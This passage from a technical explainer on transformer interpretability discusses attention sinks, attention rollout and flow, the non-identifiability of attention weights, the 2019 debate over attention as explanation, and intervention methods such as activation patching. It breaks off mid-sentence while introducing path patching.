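Although a sink contributes little, deleting it can have a large effect. In the invented head above, setting the first token's vector to zero would remove a contribution of only 0.04. Removing the token from the softmax would instead multiply the other two weights by five, from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25. Their contributions would rise from 0.30 and 0.05 to 1.50 and 0.25. The sink's weight matters because it limits the attention left for other tokens. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that all began with the same special token. When they left the token out at test time, the sink rate fell from 91% to nearly zero and the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Another model, trained without this fixed token, formed a sink on whatever token came first.

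### Sinks that do contribute something

Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, and distinguished two mechanisms. In the first, a head suppresses its output by attending to a token with almost no value vector. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the length of the sink's value vector $v_s$ has an upper limit:

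$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

When a head attends almost entirely to one token, the sink, the other tokens get too little attention to cancel a long vector from the sink. If the head also writes almost nothing, the sink's vector must be very short. In the second mechanism, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcast, the sink's vector has an ordinary length, and the head writes nearly the same vector at every position that attends to the sink.

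The large vision model DINOv2 had both kinds of sink. The first kind occurred mostly in its early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, while broadcast sinks occurred in deeper layers. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe on a heat map, so Fesser and colleagues intervened on the model to tell them apart. Setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect for the first kind but a substantial effect for broadcast sinks. Removing the attention to the sink disrupted the model in both cases.

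They then replaced the value vector of a broadcast sink with one from another image. This had much less effect than inserting the value vector of an ordinary token, so the shared vector was largely the same for different images. Like the constant $c$ above, it affects the model but carries little information about the particular input.

### Changing the architecture to remove sinks

If sinks form because softmax gives a head no way to do nothing, giving it one should make them unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate after the weighted average of the value vectors. The gate multiplies each entry of the average by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the query position. Averaged across layers, the first token received 46.7% of the attention in a model without gates and 4.8% in a model with them. In one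 layer, its share fell from 83% to 4%. The gates also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76 in the main comparison, which used 15-billion-parameter models.

A gate removes one source of misleading attention weights but adds another, because a head can put 0.8 of its attention on a meaningful token and still write almost nothing if the gate is nearly closed. Any measure of contributions in such a model has to include the gate.

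Gating may also leave some sinks in place or encourage new ones. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced suppressing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When they gave the model a separate pathway for information that every position needs, and penalised attention for carrying it, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image. Qiu and colleagues' percentages cover only the first token, so they do not show whether broadcast sinks appeared elsewhere in the gated language models.

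Besides gating, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists modified softmax functions, learned biases that can absorb attention, and changes to pre-training. One remedy is unlikely to suit every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to several components and notes that sinks also occur in models lacking one or another of these components.

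### Positions that no longer hold only their own token

In deeper layers, a position also holds information that earlier heads copied there, as the word "a" held information about Zambia in the example from HeadVis. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) gives this mixing as a reason not to use attention weights to judge which input tokens mattered.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input embedding, and expressed the responses as shares of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token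 in 30% of cases. But a simple linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The vector at a position therefore usually still identifies the token that labels its column in a heat map, but it also contains information from other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. Both of their methods begin by averaging the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer into one matrix $\bar{A}$. To represent the fact that each position also keeps its old vector, they mix in the identity matrix $I$:

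$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,\bar{A} + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices across layers, which sums the values of all paths from an input token to a later position. A path's value is the product of the weights along it.

An invented two-layer model processes the text "Aunt Mary Sue". In the first layer, "Mary" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Aunt" and 0.2 on itself, and "Sue" has 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.4 on itself. In the second layer, "Sue" has 0.8 on "Mary", 0.2 on itself and none on "Aunt". After the mixing step, "Mary" has first-layer weights of 0.4 on "Aunt" and 0.6 on itself, and "Sue" has 0.3 on "Mary" and 0.7 on itself. In the second layer, "Sue" now has 0.4 on "Mary" and 0.6 on itself.

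The only path from "Aunt" to the final "Sue" runs through "Mary", so the rollout value for "Aunt" is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. Two paths start from "Mary", one through "Mary" itself and one through "Sue", and together they give $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. The value for "Sue" is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could pass from each input token to the final position. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. The maximum is 0.4 for "Aunt", 0.7 for "Mary" (two paths carrying 0.4 and 0.3) and 0.6 for "Sue". These values do not sum to 1 because the method computes each one separately.

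| Input token | Second-layer weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Mary | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Sue | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

"Sue" does not attend to "Aunt" in the second layer, but "Aunt" may still have influenced it, while the share of "Mary" falls from 0.8 to 0.42. In a small model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the rollout and flow values for the last layer matched the effect of blanking out tokens much better than the raw weights did. For a sentiment classifier, however, all three agreed poorly with another measure of importance.

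Both methods use only attention weights, so they share most of the problems described so far. They ignore value vectors, so a sink with a weight of 0.8 counts as a major source of information even if it contributes nothing. The mixing step assumes that attention supplies half of every new vector, however little the heads wrote. Every path adds a positive amount, so paths cannot cancel each other. Averaging gives every head equal weight. Neither method accounts for what the MLPs do between attention layers.

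In language models with a causal mask, more queries can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so both methods are biased towards early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it first. *AtMan* (2023), which tried rollout on models that generate text, also notes that rollout does not take into account the model's output distribution. Flow also takes a lot of computation, which Abnar and Zuidema estimate grows sixteenfold when a text doubles in length, compared with fourfold for rollout.

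Researchers still use rollout but make narrower claims. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a vision transformer because the method stays close to the model's attention matrices, but notes that it gives the same answer whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" as propagation under the rollout approximation, not as what happens to the model's internal vectors.

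### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that, in a long enough text, knowing a head's value vectors and exact output is not enough to work out its attention weights.

For one query and $n$ key positions, let $a$ be the list of attention weights and $T$ the matrix whose $n$ rows are the vectors $W_{OV}x_k$. The head's output is $T^\top a$. Each row of $T$ has passed through a value vector with only $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, so at most $d_{\text{head}}$ of the rows can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_{\text{head}}$, there must be a non-zero list $z$ for which $T^\top z = 0$, and therefore

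$$T^\top (a + z) = T^\top a$$

The set of all such $z$ is the null space. For $a+z$ to be a possible set of attention weights, its entries must sum to 1 and none can be negative. They sum to 1 if the entries of $z$ sum to 0, which adds one condition and leaves at least $n - d_{\text{head}} - 1$ independent choices of $z$. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so no new weight is negative if $z$ is scaled down enough. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output whenever $n$ exceeds $d_{\text{head}} + 1$.

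In the smallest example, a head outputs a single number and attends to three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first pattern favours the middle token and the second favours the two outer ones, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases, so it makes no difference to them which pattern the head used.

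Current models normally process texts longer than the head's dimension. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained have a $d_{\text{head}}$ of 128 and process 4,096 tokens at a time, which leaves at least 3,967 independent choices of $z$ for the last query. Even so, the possible change in the weights can be small. If the weights in the three-token example were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, no alternative could change any of them by more than 0.02.

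The proof also takes the value vectors as given and does not show that the head's queries and keys could have produced the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises this omission because the size of the key vectors restricts which patterns a head can form. The criticism weakens the conclusion that a trained model could have had a different pattern, but not the point that two different patterns may produce the same output.

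Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Their effective attention is $a$ minus its projection onto the null space. Both patterns in the example have the same effective attention of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the token with a value of 0 gets 0, as it should. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak of attention to the separator disappears under this measure, which agrees with the norms. However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it can't be read as a set of proportions.

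Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argued that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They proposed efficient attention, which removes only those $z$ whose entries sum to 0. The resulting weights sum to 1 and give the same output as the original weights. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make them a proper set of attention weights and the only set they need to consider for a given output.

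The table applies both measures to the two patterns above and to a third one:

| Weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 1.85 | 0, 0.37, 0.74 | -0.09, 0.33, 0.76 |

The third row contradicts the claim, since the first efficient weight is negative. The induction proof fails in the step from $n$ weights to $n+1$. That step sets one weight aside and applies the result for $n$ weights to the others, but the result requires weights that sum to 1, and the others no longer do. The first two rows show another problem, which is that efficient attention gives a third of the attention to a token that has a value of 0 and so contributes nothing.

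The reply also does not refute the original theorem. Naim and Asher themselves state in a proposition that weights are not identifiable once the text is longer than $d_{\text{head}} + 1$ tokens. They also write that the earlier argument did not establish that several patterns can satisfy the constraints of softmax, but Brunner and colleagues had shown this by shrinking $z$. The reply's remaining contribution is a useful convention. Efficient attention can serve as a standard form for comparing patterns, because all patterns that give the same output have the same efficient attention.

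The experiments in the reply used text classifiers with one attention layer, built from recurrent networks or MLPs, not transformers. Replacing the weights with their efficient version left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra guarantees. Naim and Asher then replaced every weight with 1 minus itself before computing efficient attention, and the predictions shifted. This suggests that attention mattered in those classifiers, but the change was extreme. In a transformer, two attention patterns with different efficient attention must give different head outputs, but later layers may still turn both into the same prediction.

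## Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions

Many papers have presented attention weights as explanations. If a classifier labelled a film review negative and gave its largest weight to "waste", a heat map of the weights suggested that "waste" had caused the prediction. Three papers tested such conclusions in 2019 and disagreed, partly because they used "explanation" in two senses.

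An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on which of these a researcher wants. For a negative review, a heat map that highlights "waste" is plausible whether or not the model used the word. If the model recognised negative reviews by their spelling mistakes, a faithful explanation would highlight the mistakes, and few readers would find it plausible. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the words that people mark as important. They measure faithfulness by changing the input or the model and checking whether the effect matches the explanation.

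### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute were recurrent classifiers, not transformers. A typical one was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word. Each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average:

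$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a trained vector, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The attention layer comes immediately before the prediction, so no later layers complicate its effect.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by each of the other measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They also tested a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention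 layer.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

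The ranges cover the two predicted classes. Attention agreed only weakly with either measure in the BiLSTM, but it agreed much better with gradients in the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states caused the weak agreement, because a weight on the hidden state at "waste" may reflect information from other words.

A low correlation does not prove that the attention weights are wrong, since neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth. The many irrelevant words in a long text may add noise to the rankings, and Jain and Wallace conceded that the measures might still agree on the few most important words. But noise alone would not explain why the simpler model did so much better, or why gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other more than with attention.

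### Changing the weights while keeping the prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For a single alternative, the search amounts to

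$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\tilde{y}, \hat{y}) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when no word gets weight in both. With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) between two predictions is the change in the predicted probability. The limit $\epsilon$ on the TVD was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was" while the prediction stayed at 0.01.

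The formula for $\hat{y}$ makes this less surprising. A hidden state affects a two-class prediction only through the single number $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose this number is -4 for "waste" and, because the BiLSTM has spread the negative sentiment to nearby words, -4.2 for "was". Moving all the attention from "waste" to "was" changes the predicted probability of a positive review from 0.018 to 0.015. The exception in the experiments was the diagnosis of diabetes. When a record contained evidence of the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because the evidence consisted of a few informative words.

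The search shows that the prediction did not require the original weights, given those hidden states, but not that the trained model could have produced the alternative ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that these alternative weights might be very unlikely under the model's attention layer.

### Removing items until the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used an easier test, which was whether attention weights identified the hidden states that mattered to the rest of the model. These states did not have to correspond to particular input words. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences.

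Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but often not by much. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class predicted by the recurrent models that attended to sentences, perhaps because several sentences each contained enough evidence for the right answer.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed more items, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with random order and with a ranking by gradient, which here measures how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than random order. But in every model whose hidden states included context, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention was at least 1.6 times the number where attention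 needed fewer. In some models, they had to remove nearly every item before the decision changed.

Context made a large difference here too. Decisions changed sooner when each hidden state could draw only on neighbouring words, and sooner still when it contained only its own word. In these last models, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

This experiment tests faithfulness more directly than a correlation does, because it measures the effect of each removal. Its weakness is that nobody knows the smallest set of items whose removal would change a decision, as there are too many sets to try. Serrano and Smith could therefore show that attention did not give the best ranking, but not how far it fell short. They also pointed out that a change of class would be too coarse a signal for a language model, where almost any alteration may change the predicted word.

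### Testing whole models instead of single texts

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. The search was almost guaranteed to succeed, since an IMDb review averages 179 tokens and the new weights had to preserve only a single number, the model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

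Their own tests used BiLSTMs on two-class tasks. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every hidden state the same weight. On two news datasets, performance barely fell, so they excluded these from the later tests. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were similar across the eight models on the short film reviews, but varied a great deal on hospital records without diabetes. A large divergence between original and alternative weights therefore means less for those records.

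Wiegreffe and Pinter next gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simple MLP that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 (perfect) and combine the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
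|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

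The last row uses weights from a complete BiLSTM that they trained to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently. The training loss for a text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversarial model, $b$ is the original, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much their weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ rewards greater differences. One set of parameters now had to work for every text, so the adversary had much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search.

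Such adversaries still existed. On IMDb, one reached a mean divergence of 0.615, not far below the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. So more than one set of weights can accompany a model's predictions, even for complete models. But the MLP scored only 0.700 when guided by this adversary's weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the attention layer had learned something meaningful about the words from ordinary training. The results support that conclusion by showing that normal weights tend to fall on informative words, but they don't show whether the BiLSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction. An adversarial BiLSTM may attend to "was" because the hidden state at that word already contains information from "waste". The MLP cannot use that information, so it does badly with the same weights even if they accurately describe what the BiLSTM used.

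### How far the early results carry over to transformers

Nearly all this evidence came from classification, where attention may matter less than in other tasks. Bastings and Filippova cite research in which giving all tokens equal weight substantially degraded a translation model, while random weights hardly affected text classifiers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention weights when extended to question answering and inference between sentences, which suggests that the weights were harder to replace in those tasks.

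The encoder matters as well. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes LSTMs trained to make their hidden states differ more from one another. Removing items in order of attention changed these models' decisions much sooner than an ordinary LSTM's, and shuffling the weights changed their output more. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its decision quickly. The 2019 results therefore depend on the task and on how similar the hidden states are.

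Attention weights may matter more in a transformer than in a sentiment classifier, because a transformer's heads often have to find one particular earlier token, as in question answering. But the residual stream mixes information from many positions, much as a BiLSTM does, and many layers separate most heads from the output, which could make the weights matter less. A transformer also has no single weight for each word, so a user must choose a head and a layer, or a rule for combining them, before testing whether the weights are faithful. Serrano and Smith cautioned that models with several heads might behave differently, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the debate as resting largely on encoder classifiers. The correlations and removal counts from 2019 are therefore not reliable estimates for current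 language models.

### The case for measuring input importance directly

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had neglected the simpler question of what the explanation was for. The implicit goal of most papers was to show a model's developer which input words had mattered most to a prediction. For that purpose, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, and saliency methods, which are designed to measure input importance, already existed.

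The simplest ones use the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to a word's embedding $x_i$. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the word would alter the output, from saliency, which is how much the actual word contributed. The gradient alone measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of saliency:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradient is larger for the first input, but all of the output comes from the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, which are the inputs' actual contributions. A gradient can also be close to zero when a model is very confident. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one. Occlusion removes each word in turn and measures the change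 in the output, which takes one extra run per word.

Unlike attention weights, these methods usually take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output. They also need little compute, since gradients take only one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova saw no good reason to prefer attention for explaining predictions, although they considered its role inside a model a good research subject.

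Their argument shows that saliency methods address the right question, but not that any particular method answers it correctly, and they endorsed none. Removing words can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may drop because the text is unusual. Scores for single words also cannot describe how words combine. In "not bad", the two words together have an effect that neither has alone.

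### Comparisons on large language models

Huang and Chan (2026) compared last-layer attention with saliency methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They randomly blanked out word embeddings with probabilities based on each method's scores. They measured sufficiency by mostly keeping the high-scoring words and checking how well the model preserved its original output, and comprehensiveness by mostly removing those words and checking how much the output changed.

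An earlier version of this test was flawed because methods with higher average scores kept more words. On IMDb, random scores kept about 80 words and simple gradients about 21, so random scores came out ahead on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.087. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods kept the same expected share of the text.

After the correction, attention had average sufficiency scores of 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other. The gradient-based methods scored about the same, and random scores got 0.43 and 0.37. On comprehensiveness, attention scored 0.77 and 0.51, almost identical to the 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. The gradient methods did better on one model, scoring 0.86 to 0.89, but not clearly better on the other. That advantage came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets,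 attention scored 0.57 on that model and the gradient methods scored 0.54 to 0.55.

These results give little support to attention as an explanation, but they do not show that gradients are reliably better. Huang and Chan also propose a method that combines attention with value vectors and gradients, to reflect what a head copies and how this affects the output. Their method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but not the best sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only when the test retained or removed more than half of the text, so none was good at finding a few decisive words.

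### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging the weights of all heads treats a head that finds the answer in the same way as one that attends to a sink. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of text $s$ the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} c_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $c_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they hid random halves of the input from every head and measured how much less likely the model became to produce its original response. This took 32 runs for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new text requires no further removals.

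In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model, AT2 consistently predicted the effect of removing text better than averaged attention or gradients did. It performed about as well as a method that repeatedly removes parts of every new text. When Phi-3.5-mini reported the length of a player's shortest field goal, AT2 gave high scores to the relevant words, while averaged attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Coefficients learned on a general training set also worked well on other tasks.

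Attention weights can therefore contain enough information to rank parts of the input faithfully, provided that interventions are used to determine how to combine the weights. But a high coefficient in AT2 does not show that a head caused the response. A head could attend to the right words and contribute nothing useful to the response, and AT2 would still rely on it because its attention predicts which words matter.

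ExpNet also learns from attention patterns, but its target is human judgement. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes a small network that predicts which tokens annotators marked as the reason for a label. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of BERT, which are the weights to and from BERT's special classification token in each of the 12 heads. ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on a third, with each of the three tasks serving as the test once. People annotated the hate-speech training data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training data for the other two tasks. All three tests used human annotations.

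| Method (F1 against human marks) | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best other method, excluding random | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scores highest on every task, but the comparison favours it because it could vary how many tokens it marked in each text, while the established methods had to mark the same number in every text of a dataset. On the grammar task, the established methods all scored below random marking, and ExpNet's confidence interval, 0.389 to 0.547, starts just above the random score.

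Mihaila prefers to judge explanations by their agreement with people because removing words has the problems that Bastings and Filippova described. But this measures only plausibility. If BERT had recognised negative reviews by their spelling mistakes, ExpNet would have scored lower for highlighting them. The scores also don't cover BERT's errors, which are often what a developer most needs to understand, because training and testing used only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

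## Measuring what a head causes by intervening on it

To find out what a head contributes, researchers change part of its computation while the model runs, let the later layers run on the result, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. Removing words from the text instead can show which words matter to the model, but not which heads use them. What researchers learn from changing a head depends on which part of its computation they change.

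| Intervention | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The head's whole output | Whether the head matters |
| Edge blocking | One query position's access to one key position | Whether that attention matters |
| Query, key or value patching | One of the head's three inputs | Which information matters, and whether it affects where the head attends or what it copies |
| Path patching | One head's effect on one chosen later component | Which route the effect takes |

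Each intervention needs a measure of the output and a baseline, the value that replaces whatever the intervention removes. A common measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. The baseline may be zero, an average over many texts, or a value from one other text, and the choice can change the result considerably.

### Removing a whole head

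The first large tests of this kind came from research on pruning, which tries to make models smaller. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel and colleagues (2019) set the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and found that most heads contributed little to performance. Voita and colleagues (2019) instead trained a switch for each head, with a penalty that favored using fewer heads. Both groups could remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

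These results show that a model can do without many heads on a given task, but they don't show that those heads do nothing. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so testing heads one at a time would make both look unimportant, even if the model fails when both are removed.

The measured effect also depends on the baseline that replaces the head's output. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on one text and 1.5 on average over similar texts. If later layers don't respond, setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit difference by 2.0, while replacing the output with its average over those texts lowers the difference by only 0.5. The average keeps the 1.5 that the head adds regardless of the text's details, so a researcher who wants to know how the head uses this particular text should use the average as the baseline.

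*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing a head's output with an average or with values from another text, because both remove only the information that varies between texts. Zeros also remove what is constant, and they can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Values from another text are real outputs of the head, but a single replacement can be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average over several.

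Even the broad conclusion can depend on the kind of intervention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares two ways of disabling layers during factual recall. Severing attention layers reduced the measured effect by only 8.25% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and hardly changed it in a related DeepSeek model. But knocking out early attention layers one at a time greatly reduced recall in both models. The paper treats the second experiment as more reliable.

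### Blocking the attention between two tokens

Edge blocking, also called attention knockout, stops a query position from reading a key position. In the "Aunt Mary" example, the last "Mary" gave weights of 0.844 to "Sue", 0.114 to "Sally" and 0.042 to "visiting". We can block "Sue" by setting its weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged, or by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The second method raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269, so a change in the output could come from losing "Sue" or from the extra attention to "Sally".

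*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses edge blocking to find out when facts reach the last token of a prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention from that token to the subject of the sentence in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. Information about the relation, such as which sport someone plays, arrived before information about the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) ran a similar experiment with prompts in English and other languages and found that blocking attention to the subject or the relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20.

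The 2023 experiments blocked edges in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, so they located a route between two positions, not a single head. Blocking may also do damage simply by disturbing the computation. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this by blocking other kinds of edge in the same layers. For example, if a model must choose between options that each have a name and a description, researchers can compare the effect of hiding the descriptions with that of hiding the names.

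A blocked edge may also carry information that came from other tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found heads that seemed to get part of the answer from the words expressing the relation. When it blocked attention from the earlier relation words to the subject, the correct answer ranked lower among the tokens those words supported. Some information about the subject had already moved into the relation words, so an edge to one of them carried that information too.

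### Patching one input at a time

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a second text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching an activation $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{other}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's list of logits on text $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ turns that list into one number, such as the logit difference. The arrow means that $n$ takes its value from the other text. The model then recomputes everything that depends on $n$. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting an activation from the clean text into a run on the other one. This tests whether the activation can restore a behaviour, while the formula above tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

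A head normally computes its queries, keys and values from the same residual-stream vectors, but a patch can change the input to only one of the three. Patching the query at one position can change how that position distributes its attention. Patching the key at one position can change how much every later position attends to it. Patching a value changes what the head copies but not its attention pattern. If only the query patch destroys a behaviour, the relevant information was at the query position and influenced where the head attended. Later methods narrow the patch to single features or to singular vectors of $W_{QK}$.

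### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known use of these methods is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because its test required more than ranking the right name above the other.

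Wang and colleagues computed their baseline by averaging over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, and averaging over them would have preserved that information. They averaged only over sentences built from the same template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

To follow the computation from head to head, they introduced path patching. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one later component, the receiver:

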